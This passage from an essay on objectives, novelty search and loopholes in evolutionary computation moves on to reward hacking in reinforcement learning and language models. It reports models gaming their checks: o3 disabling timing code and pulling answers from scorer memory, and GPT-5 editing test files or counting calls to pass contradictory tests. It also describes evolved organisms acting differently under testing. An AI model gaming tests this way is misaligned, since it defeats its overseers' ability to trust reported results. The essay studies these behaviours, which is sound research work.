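Lehman and Stanley then tried a harder problem, making a two-legged robot walk when its only sensors showed whether each foot was touching the ground. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered an average of 4.04 metres in 15 simulated seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when the researchers selected for distance. The best single walker covered 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with selection for distance. About 80% of the novelty runs produced a regular stepping motion, while more than 40% of the distance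 runs did not and ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

This comparison was less even than the one in the mazes because the novelty score used the robot's position at every second, while the distance score used only the start and the finish. Lehman and Stanley argue that a fitness score could not include the extra positions without favouring a particular style of walking. They also ran no control with random selection, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from rewarding novelty and how much from no longer rewarding distance.

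Lehman and Stanley expect novelty search to increase complexity, because once a population has tried the limited number of simple behaviours, anything new has to be more complex. They see the method as a faster version of Gould's passive trend. Their experiments don't test this well. In both the medium maze and the walking task, the networks from novelty search had about a third as many connections as those selected on performance. NEAT adds connections as a run goes on, and the fitness-based runs took three times as long to solve the medium maze, which may explain some of the difference there. Lehman and Stanley also did not measure how many connections each robot needed, or whether that number rose during a run.

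### Do ambitious goals hide their own stepping stones?

Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be deceptive, so the results do not show how common deception is elsewhere. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they argue more broadly that deception generally gets worse as objectives become more ambitious, leaving search with less useful guidance. A fitness score usually rewards resemblance to the goal, but the forms that lead to a distant goal may look nothing like it. A robot that swings its legs may fall over sooner than one that stands still, so a score for distance can eliminate the swinging that walking requires.

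The best-known evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. It showed users 15 images at a time and bred new ones from those they liked. Each image came from a small network that calculated the brightness and colour of every pixel from its position, and the NEAT algorithm mutated these networks. Users could publish an image for others to continue from. One line of descent produced a skull after 74 generations, and its earlier images looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users who arrived wanting to make a particular picture often found the site frustrating.

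Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to re-evolve six of these images by making each one the target. They used Picbreeder's software and scored candidates on how closely their pixels matched the target. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with populations of 150 instead of 15.

| Target | Runs that succeeded | Generations originally needed | Connections in the original | Average connections when evolved again |
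|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 of 20 | 1 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 12 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | 5 | 12 | none succeeded |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | 90 | 75 | none succeeded |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | 74 | 57 | none succeeded |

The successful runs took thousands of generations on average. The score could guide evolution to the Simple image, since 19 of 20 runs matched it when the researchers supplied the right network structure and left evolution to adjust five connection weights. Woolley and Stanley doubt that a better measure of resemblance would have helped with the harder images. The Eye's ancestors looked nothing like an eye for about seven generations, so a more accurate measure would have penalized them more. Woolley and Stanley also think rewarding resemblance encourages evolution to patch the image piece by piece, which would explain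 the larger networks.

These results are good evidence that resemblance to the target is a poor guide to stepping stones, but weaker evidence that searching without a goal is a better way to get a skull. The surviving record of Picbreeder contains 9,758 published images, and Woolley and Stanley picked their targets from the site after those images had evolved. Nobody has shown that a second Picbreeder would produce a skull. Woolley and Stanley accept that NEAT discovered the skull only once, but reply that whether an algorithm can keep producing interesting things may matter more than whether it can repeat one of them. That is reasonable if the aim is open-ended evolution, but it does not help an engineer who needs a particular result.

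Some methods that pursue a goal can reach these targets. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, note that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, works well on them if the network's structure is fixed in advance. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, used gradient descent to train a network to reproduce the Picbreeder skull, then compared how it and the evolved network represented the image. The trained network had split up information that belonged together and tangled up features that should have been independent. The evolved network had much less of this disorder, and changing its weights varied the image in more meaningful ways. The researchers hypothesize that this disorder makes a network harder to build on, but they do not claim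 that gradient descent always causes it.

### Is it enough to remove the goal?

Picbreeder had no overall objective, but its users chose images according to their own taste. Earle and colleagues replaced the users with vision-language models, AI systems that take both images and text as input. The models chose which images to breed, publish and continue from, without a stated objective. Each archive came from 2,000 sessions, and the researchers ran each setting six times.

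The models' archives contained dozens of near-copies of the same shapes. They scored 0.614 on a measure of how much their images differed in appearance, almost the same as archives produced by random choices (0.612) and lower than the human archive (0.681). Giving the models 1,000 different personalities raised the score to 0.665, but 10% to 20% of the images in archives made with many personalities were noisy patterns that depicted nothing recognizable.

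There is only one human archive, so some of its advantage could be luck. Even so, the experiment suggests that Picbreeder's success depended on who was choosing and how much their preferences differed, as well as on the absence of a goal.

### Novelty is a reward too

A novelty score is an explicit objective. It has no fixed target, but the designer must choose which differences count. In the mazes, Lehman and Stanley counted differences in final position, which is what matters for reaching an exit.

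They tested how much this choice mattered by changing the description on the hard maze. Recording 200 positions along the robot's path, which described each behaviour with 400 numbers, did not significantly slow the search. Dividing the maze into 16 squares and recording only the square where the robot stopped made the search about three times slower, but it still worked. When they recorded only the robot's distance from the exit, novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because two robots in different corridors can be equally far from the exit and so count as the same. The description can therefore be very detailed or very coarse, as long as it separates the stepping stones from the dead ends.

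Novelty search can also fail if the space of behaviours is too open. When the researchers removed two of the outer walls, robots could reach new places just by driving off in a slightly different direction. Novelty search solved this version in five of 100 runs, compared with two of 100 for fitness-based search. The 400-dimensional description did no harm, so the problem depends on how many behaviours are easy to produce and lead nowhere, as well as on how many are possible. In a closed maze, robots soon run out of new places to reach unless they steer better, so the walls provide some of the guidance that a good objective would.

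### Better goals, or more of them

When one objective fails, another may still work. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, repeated the maze experiments with an additional fitness score. They marked points along the real route and rewarded robots for each point passed, plus any progress towards the next one. Selecting for closeness to the exit again solved the hard maze in only four of 30 runs. Selecting for progress along the marked route took 26,954 tests on average to solve it, compared with 33,320 for novelty search.

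The designer had to know the route, though, and on a hard problem usually nobody does. Woolley and Stanley's fastest method relied on human judgement instead. Six volunteers picked promising robots and could ask for a short novelty search to produce more options. They solved the hard maze after an average of 7,481 tests and 32 choices. But they could see the whole maze, and people may have less insight into other problems.

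Another approach keeps the goal but restricts which candidates compete with each other. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, divides the space of behaviours into cells and keeps the best candidate so far in each one. It repeatedly mutates some of these candidates, tests the offspring and assigns each one to the cell that matches its behaviour. If the goal is to use little energy, a robot that uses 3 units replaces one in the same cell that uses 5, but a robot that uses 9 units also stays if its cell was empty. A stepping stone can therefore survive even if it scores far below the best candidates in other cells.

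Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) argue in *Objectives Are All You Need* that one can get the same benefit without measuring variety. They split the objective into as many as 64 smaller ones, for instance by adding up a robot's rewards separately for each region of the maze. They then chose each parent by lexicase selection, which puts the objectives in a new random order, keeps only the candidates that do best on the first, and narrows these down using each following objective in turn until one is left.

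Suppose robot A scores 9 in the east of the maze and 0 in the west, B scores 5 in each, and C scores 0 in the east and 8 in the west. B has the highest total, so ordinary selection would favour it. Lexicase selection picks A if it considers the east score first and C if it considers the west score first, and never picks B. Specialists like A and C therefore survive, and their descendants may later combine their skills.

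Boldi's team compared lexicase selection with MAP-Elites in ten runs of each setting. One task was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. A tour of 63 squares scores nearly perfectly, but it may have to change almost completely to include the last square. With 16 or 64 objectives, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites. In a deceptive maze, both methods reached the best possible score, but lexicase selection reached it sooner. When the maze objective was not divided, lexicase selection failed.

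Boldi and colleagues also used a maze where the aim was to find low-energy ways of reaching as many places as possible. They conclude that diversity methods generally explore better on such problems, although dividing the reward into 64 objectives by region beat MAP-Elites here too. The outcome depended on how they divided the reward. Splitting it by time instead of place worked about as well in the deceptive maze, but they warn that a split unrelated to the kind of variety wanted may lead to poor exploration. The designer therefore still has to choose what kind of variety to encourage, but can do so when dividing the objective.

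Their results also fit those from the Z80 soup, where connected niches with 32 different tasks solved polynomials that whole populations with a single task could not. In both cases there were many explicit goals, and candidates good at only one of them could still reproduce.

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2019, goes further by changing the tasks as well. It pairs each simulated walker with an obstacle course and trains the walker to cross it. It periodically mutates the courses, keeping new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers and preferring those that differ most from earlier courses. It also tries walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's current walker if another does better, so what a walker learns on one course can help it on another. Wang's team found that training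 a walker from scratch on the hardest courses POET had solved did not work. Each course has an explicit objective, and people chose the types of obstacle, but nobody had to plan the order in which the walkers met them.

Recent methods still combine goals with novelty. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) adds the two in a weighted score for deceptive problems. *SCOPE* (2026), a system that evolves scoring programs to guide a search, lets programs compete on novelty only if they already meet a quality standard, because novelty alone could preserve programs that are different but consistently useless.

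Woolley and Stanley warned in 2013 that putting a deceptive objective back into the search can bring back the deception. In the maze at the start of this section, a standard based on closeness to the exit could reject the robot at (6, 0) before its novelty was considered. The value of a quality standard therefore depends on whether the stepping stones can meet it.

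## Do explicit fitness functions produce loopholes instead of complex behaviour?

When an objective is deceptive, the best score stops rising well short of the maximum, so the designer can see that the search has failed. A loophole is harder to notice because the score is high even though the intended behaviour is missing. A longer run or a larger population may eventually overcome deception, but it also makes evolution more likely to find a loophole.

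Much of the evidence about loopholes in artificial evolution comes from a collection by Lehman and colleagues, who asked researchers in the field for first-hand accounts of surprising results and chose 32 of the 90 submissions. Some describe scores that did not measure what the researcher wanted, and others describe bugs in a simulator or in hardware. The rest describe solutions that were better than the researchers expected or that resembled those found in nature.

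### What evolved and how researchers repaired it

Karl Sims wanted his simulated creatures to walk, crawl or find some other way of moving over land, so he scored each one on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, stiff bodies and fell over. Some also somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further. Height alone can earn a good score, because a rigid 10-metre pole that topples with its foot in place moves its centre of mass 5 metres sideways, an average of half a metre per second without using muscles. Sims fixed this by first running the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, and measuring movement only after that.

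Peter Krcah found that fixing one loophole can create another. He evolved creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a motionless tower whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so that a tower could not score well by standing still. Some of the new winners were long poles with heavy heads that kicked off, fell head first and swung their feet into the air. They scored nearly ten times as high as the earlier jumpers.

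Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, made of small cells, to move across the ground, but a loophole in their physics simulator directly favoured simpler bodies. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved bodies of only a few cells, and during the long steps their undersides sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected the overlap by pushing the robots upwards, which gave them free energy, and they vibrated across the ground at high speed. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

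The loopholes in program repair also led to simpler behaviour. GenProg, a system that fixes faulty programs by evolving them, scores each candidate on the number of tests it passes. In one evaluation, researchers gave it a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. Their tests checked only whether the output was in order, and the evolved program always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. When researchers in another project limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none. In both cases, the researchers changed the score or prohibited the behaviour, and eventually got programs that worked.

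Charles Ofria encountered a loophole in Avida while studying how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. Organisms that perform rewarded tasks also reproduce faster, which would have confused the results, so he tried to stop reproduction rates from rising. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent.

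Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs. Lehman and colleagues compare this to "playing dead" in front of a predator.

Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main environment. Organisms evolved to perform a rewarded task only some of the time. One that performed it half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test. It had to look slow only once, because the system tested new mutants but not their unmutated offspring. Finally, Ofria tracked reproduction rates along each lineage and deleted any organism that tried to reproduce faster than its ancestors had.

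Unlike an ordinary fitness function, Ofria's test only removed organisms. Fast reproduction was still an advantage outside the test, so selection favoured any mutant that reproduced slowly during the test and quickly afterwards. The Z80 programs that saved time only during their test evolved under a similar difference between conditions during the test and outside it.

### When a loophole wins

A loophole must both score highly and be easier to reach than the intended behaviour. In an invented example, a population has 1,000 members, and each offspring has a one in 1,000 chance of gaining any particular useful mutation. A variant with a higher score leaves twice as many offspring as its rivals, so it fills the population in about ten generations (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The loophole needs one mutation, while the intended behaviour needs five in a fixed order.

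| What has to evolve | Approximate time until it first appears |
|---|---|
| The loophole | 1 generation |
| The intended behaviour, if every mutation raises the score | 45 generations |
| The intended behaviour, if only the fifth mutation raises the score and the first four are harmless | at least 700 generations |
| The intended behaviour, if only the fifth mutation raises the score and partial versions cannot survive | 10¹² generations |

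In the third case, a single line of descent would need an average of 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 generations to collect all five mutations, even if it never lost one. The fastest of 1,000 independent lines would take about 700 generations. Lines in a real population share ancestors, so a real population would probably take longer. In the last case, all five mutations have to occur in the same offspring, and the chance of that is one in 10¹⁵.

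The loophole appears first in every case, even when the score rewards each step towards the intended behaviour. A better solution can still replace it if it gets only part of the possible score, but if it gets the maximum, selection stops favouring further steps towards the intended behaviour. Krcah's falling poles scored so far above his real jumpers that even a much better jumper would have lost to them.

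Selection also favours immediate gains regardless of their later effects. When researchers let populations evolve their own mutation rates, expecting better results, the rates evolved to zero. This helped in the short run because most mutations are harmful, but it prevented later adaptation.

Evolution is also more likely to find a behaviour that many genomes produce. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the connections between two light sensors and two wheels so that a small robot would drive to a light. They wanted to see whether evolution would find a well-known design that steers gently from side to side. Instead, many of the robots spun their way to the light in loops. A very wide range of connection strengths produced spinning, while the well-known design needed a delicate balance. Spinning was a legitimate solution, and it worked better at high motor speeds, but a loophole that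 many genomes produce would also be easier for evolution to find.

An experiment by Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune gives the clearest example of a loophole replacing complex behaviour. They wanted neural networks to learn during their lifetimes which objects were safe to eat. They changed the edible objects at random each generation so that networks could not inherit the answer, but they always alternated food and poison. The high-scoring networks had almost no connections or internal neurons and ignored most of what they sensed. These networks ate after meeting poison and refused after meeting food, so they could perform perfectly by remembering only the last result. Presenting the objects in random order removed the loophole.

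### Loose and exact rewards

GenProg's sorting test checked only that the output was in order, so an empty list passed. A test that also required the output to contain the same numbers as the input would have rejected it. Avida is stricter, since it rewards a task only once and only when the output is fully correct.

The limit on repeated rewards matters because without it, a small exploit can earn a very large score. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved an agent to score points in the Atari game Q\*bert. It learned to lure an enemy off the platform by jumping off with it. The game awarded points for killing the enemy but, because of a bug, did not count the agent's own death as a lost life, so the agent could repeat the trick until the time limit. It also found a sequence of moves after which the first level never ended and points kept accumulating. This raised the best known score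 from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

Exact rewards, however, give no credit for a near miss, as in Lenski's populations rewarded only for EQU. A looser score can guide a population towards a difficult goal, but it may also reward behaviour that doesn't lead there. Avida's exact rewards for simpler functions avoid much of this trade-off.

A precise comparison is also useless if a candidate can tamper with it. In another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output stored in text files. One program deleted the files when it ran, so the scoring code had nothing to compare against and gave every program a perfect score. The comparison was reasonable, but the programs should not have had access to the files.

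Thorough tests can also show that a result that looks like cheating is valid. Babak Hodjat evolved sets of rules for a multiplexer problem, in which the rules must choose which input signal to pass on. One solution had fewer rules than seemed possible, so the experimenters suspected a bug in the scoring. They checked every possible case and found no mistakes. The solution needed fewer rules because it used the order in which the software evaluated them as part of its logic.

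Another way to tighten a score is to include more of the intended behaviour. In *Evolving Sims's creatures for bipedal gait*, Azarbadegan, Broz and Nehaniv rewarded creatures for moving and carrying at the same time, and penalized them for falling. The creatures evolved two-legged bodies and a stepping gait. The researchers had also biased the bodies towards specialized limbs, so the score was not the only cause of this result.

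### How much do the anecdotes prove?

The collection is good evidence that loopholes occur in many kinds of systems, but it can't be used to estimate how often. Contributors were asked for surprises, and nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. Lehman and colleagues call it a "greatest hits" collection and suggest surveying researchers to find out how common surprises are.

Journal articles have the opposite bias and underreport loopholes, because researchers usually fix a loophole, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* keeps its loopholes in a reel of "bloopers", separate from the main results. Neither kind of record includes loopholes that nobody noticed.

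Many of the same systems later produced the behaviour their designers wanted. After Sims fixed his simulations, some creatures swam like water snakes and others crawled like inchworms. Cheney's soft robots evolved opposing groups of muscles, and some had stiff, bone-like supports that allowed longer limbs. In these cases the loopholes delayed complex behaviour but did not prevent it. Still, closing a loophole does not guarantee complexity. Many of Sims's later walkers only shuffled along, and some rocked themselves forward by waving one limb in the air.

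Whether a result is a loophole or a clever solution also depends on what the researcher wanted. Laura Grabowski and colleagues rewarded Avida organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalized them for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too many. One organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution, and it is more sophisticated than the researchers had expected. But a fixed count would presumably fail on a trail of a different length, so someone who wanted a general trail-follower might have called it a loophole.

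Antoine Cully and colleagues simulated a six-legged robot and used MAP-Elites to find its fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no robot could walk with all six feet in the air the whole time, but the evolved robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This met the stated condition exactly, and it suited their purpose of collecting many different gaits that a robot could use after damage.

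Loopholes can require fairly complex behaviour. Returning an empty list is simpler than sorting, but Ofria's organisms had to distinguish the test inputs from others and behave differently when they received them. When he removed that clue, they evolved a different strategy that used random inputs. Each repair blocked the easiest way through the test, somewhat as evolving parasites made simple defences useless in Avida. The published account doesn't include the number of instructions these strategies needed, so it doesn't show whether functional complexity rose with each repair.

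These accounts show that an explicit objective can lead to loopholes, but not that removing it would have produced anything more complex, because none of them compares the same system with and without one.

### Cheap solutions without a stated goal

A system with no stated objective has no loopholes in this sense, because it has no score that could differ from the designer's aim. Its populations may still settle on something very simple, as in an early example, Walter Fontana's "Turing gas". It contained functions written in the lambda calculus, a formal language in which functions can take other functions as input. The system picked two at random, applied the first to the second and added the result to the population. It then removed a function to keep the total constant.

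The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, often took over the whole population. When it is applied to another identity function, the result is a third, so it can reproduce without any complicated code. Mathis, Patel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Self Organization in Computation & Chemistry* that simple copying functions are also likely to appear in a random starting population. As copies accumulate, they crowd out everything else, and the number of different functions falls towards one.

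Nobody had set a goal for the gas, so this outcome was not a failure in the way that Sims's falling creatures were. But Fontana and his colleague Leo Buss wanted to study richer forms of organization, so they changed the rules to deal with the copiers, much as Sims had done to deal with falling. In some runs, whenever a collision would have copied one of the two functions, the system discarded the result and returned both unchanged. Groups of functions then emerged that kept producing one another, although none of them copied itself directly. These groups tended to recover when the researchers added random functions.

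The ban may have been less necessary than it first seemed. Mathis and colleagues reran the original code with far more computing power and found that complex, stable organizations arose more often than the earlier work had suggested. Some appeared even under the settings that Fontana and Buss had associated with simple copiers. The organizations resisted collapse into a trivial state, but the researchers could not easily combine them into larger ones. "Complex" here describes a network of different functions that maintain one another, though no single function needs many parts.

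Very small replicators also appeared in Coreworld, the "computational chemistry" that Rasmussen, Feldberg and Hindsholm helped to develop in *Core-Evolution*. Its programs ran at the same time in a shared memory, and each operation used up some of a local supply of energy. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues recount that replicators made of only two instructions, one to copy code and one to start a new process, often took over. Selection for fast copying also shortened genomes in Tierra, but Coreworld's replicators arose without a hand-written ancestor.

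The Coreworld researchers also added a more complex replicator that already worked. It failed to take over, and mutations caused by its own copying eventually drove it to extinction. Like Tierra's longer genomes, it had more places where copying errors could occur.

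## What does research on misspecified rewards in AI training show?

AI systems in training also exploit loopholes. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Some have measured how often it happens, which Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes cannot show. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. The agent's policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule that turns its observations into actions.

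### How reinforcement learning compares with evolution

Reinforcement learning and evolution under a fitness function both try out variants and move towards those that score better. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "optimising" for any search that produces a series of candidate policies and tends towards higher reward, a definition that covers both processes. One of its examples of a flawed objective is an attempt to evolve a circuit that would produce its own oscillating signal. The circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead.

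Reinforcement learning can also follow the same mathematics as natural selection. In one simple form, each update multiplies the probability of an action by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose an agent exploits a loophole once in 1,000 attempts, and each update doubles the odds that it will. After ten updates, it exploits the loophole about half the time. A mutation that doubles an organism's number of offspring spreads at the same rate, with generations in place of updates.

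Reinforcement learning differs from artificial evolution mainly in how new variants arise. Artificial evolution usually changes genomes at random and gives each candidate a single score. Reinforcement learning uses the rewards that followed particular actions to estimate which way to adjust every weight in the network, so it can improve millions of weights at once. But it often trains only one network, so there are no separate lineages in which a low-scoring stepping stone could survive. It also always has an explicit objective, because the networks do not copy themselves and would not change without a reward. These experiments can therefore show what explicit objectives lead to, but not what would evolve without them.

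### When is a flawed reward safe?

Skalse and colleagues distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy reward that the designer actually uses in training. If J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average, the proxy is hackable when there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

Moving from π′ to π then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

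One example is a robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally, so the true reward is the number of rooms the robot cleans. The table compares two policies under two proxy rewards.

| Policy | Proxy that rewards only the attic | Proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |

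The attic-only proxy is hackable because it scores the worse policy higher. The other proxy scores the two policies equally, and no other choice of rooms produces a reversal.

That second proxy is safe only if the robot never acts at random. For example, a robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable.

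Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If policies may include random choices, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. They first show this for policies that can make a random choice at the start and stick to it. Let A be the best policy and C the worst according to both rewards. Suppose policy B lies 30% of the way from C to A on the true reward but 60% of the way on the proxy. A policy that follows A with probability 45% and C otherwise is better than B on the true reward but worse on the proxy. Such reversals are impossible only if both rewards place every policy at the same point between C and A.

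With a finite set of policies, there is always at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, but the designer still has to find it.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts any reversal, including those that training would almost certainly never encounter. For example, an agent that solved climate change while learning to wash dishes would score badly on a dishwashing proxy. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

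*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking closer to ordinary use. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for a reasonable proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. Suppose a robot learns to clean only the attic, one of three rooms. It is hacking its reward if the base policy cleans each room 80% of the time, an average of 2.4 clean rooms, but it is an improvement if the base policy cleans each room only 20% of the time, an average of 0.6. A flawed reward can therefore still be useful when the base policy is poor.

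### Do more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether stronger agents do more damage with a flawed reward. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during the COVID pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy and then measured the true reward. The largest networks were between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

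| Flaw in the proxy | Proxies tested | Proxies that led to low true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right aims, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| A different measure of the same aim | 4 | 3 |
| Right measure, but over too small an area | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In one of these, the true aim was to shorten journeys and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Stopping it can raise the average speed. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to merge. If it merges and all ten slow to 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If it stays on the ramp and the other nine travel at 30, the average is 27, but the waiting car never completes its journey.

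Greater capability sometimes raised the true reward instead of lowering it. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, used a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

Whether the COVID result is a failure depends on what counts as the true reward. The proxy omitted the political damage from restrictions, and larger networks imposed restrictions before intensive-care wards began to fill. This kept average intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this behavior as a failure because early restrictions might cause unrest, but a public health official might consider it good policy.

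The experiment is good evidence that greater capability can turn a harmless flaw into a harmful one. It does not show how common this is, because the researchers wrote the flaws deliberately. Network size is also only one measure of capability. Pan and colleagues list as harmless a Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, yet training an agent on it for longer eventually reduced the true reward.

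### Tools and exploits in hide-and-seek

A simple reward can also produce behaviour that its designers did not expect to be possible. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. At each step after a preparation period, hiders received 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching or using objects.

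| Approximate number of games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase, and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
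| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

In the fifth strategy, "box surfing", a seeker stands on a box, grips it and moves along with it. This works because the simulation lets agents move by applying a force to themselves even when they are not touching the ground. Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when hiders locked the ramps. They list box surfing among the agents' exploits of small inaccuracies in the design. Packt Hub describes others, including hiders that used the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area and seekers that ran at a wall with a ramp and launched themselves upwards.

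Box surfing exploited a loophole, but it also led to more complex behavior. Hiders had to secure every box as well as the ramps, which took more work and better coordination. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes during the preparation period than a single hider. The effect of box surfing on hiders resembles that of parasites on their hosts in Avida.

Baker and colleagues closed another loophole by changing the reward. Hiders could avoid being seen by running away from the play area behind a box, so the researchers gave agents a reward of −10 for going too far outside that area. The final reward therefore included this fix as well as the rules of the game.

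Other agents in the same study received a bonus for reaching rarely visited states, a method similar to novelty search. They moved boxes most when the bonus depended only on the boxes' positions, and much less when it also depended on details such as rotation and speed. As in Lehman and Stanley's mazes, the result depended on which differences the designer counted as new.

Hide-and-seek provides limited evidence about complexity. The researchers identified strategies by watching the agents and tracking how objects moved, and did not count how many parts of a network each strategy needed. They acknowledge that this environment probably would not produce more than six stages. Skills learned in the game also transferred only modestly. Agents trained on hide-and-seek learned faster and finished with higher rewards than both comparison groups on three of five new tasks.

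### How often do language models exploit their tests?

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from a large collection of human writing and code, a stage called pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve them on tasks, including programming tasks that automated tests can score. As with GenProg, a program can pass the tests without doing what its user wants.

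METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited its tests in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks. The rate was more than 43 times higher on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies at least 30%. This is possibly because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, it exploited the scoring in every run.

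In another task, METR asked o3 to write a fast program and compared its output with a correct answer. o3's code disabled the function that made the timing accurate, then searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned it. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes METR's results for one task in which changing the instructions had little effect. The rate of cheating was 80% with the original instructions, 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat" and 95% when it asked for methods the designer had probably intended. METR ran each version only 20 times, so the increase amounts to three runs and could easily be due to chance.

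METR points out that these tests are only indirect evidence about rewards, because the model receives none during an evaluation. METR infers that exploits earned rewards in training and that the behavior carried over to similar tasks.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests for existing programming tasks so that no program could both pass them and meet the written specification. The tasks were short problems from LiveCodeBench and repairs to real software from SWE-bench. In "one-off" tasks, they changed one expected answer. In "conflicting" tasks, they added a test that contradicted another, for example by requiring the same function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. Any program that passes must have exploited the tests, so the researchers did not have to judge which solutions were honest. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.

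| Tasks | Instructions | Share of tasks GPT-5 passed by an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | strict | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | looser | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | strict | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | strict, with an option to report a faulty task and stop | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | strict | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | looser | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | strict | 1% |

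The strict instructions told the model to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. They nearly eliminated exploits on the short problems but had much less effect on SWE-bench. A model's reward-hacking rate therefore depends on the setting. Hiding the tests reduced exploits to almost zero but made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks.

Some exploits were simple, such as editing the test file. Others required code that a legitimate solution would not need. For example, a program could pass the conflicting tests by counting how often the function had run, then returning 4 the first time and 5 the second.

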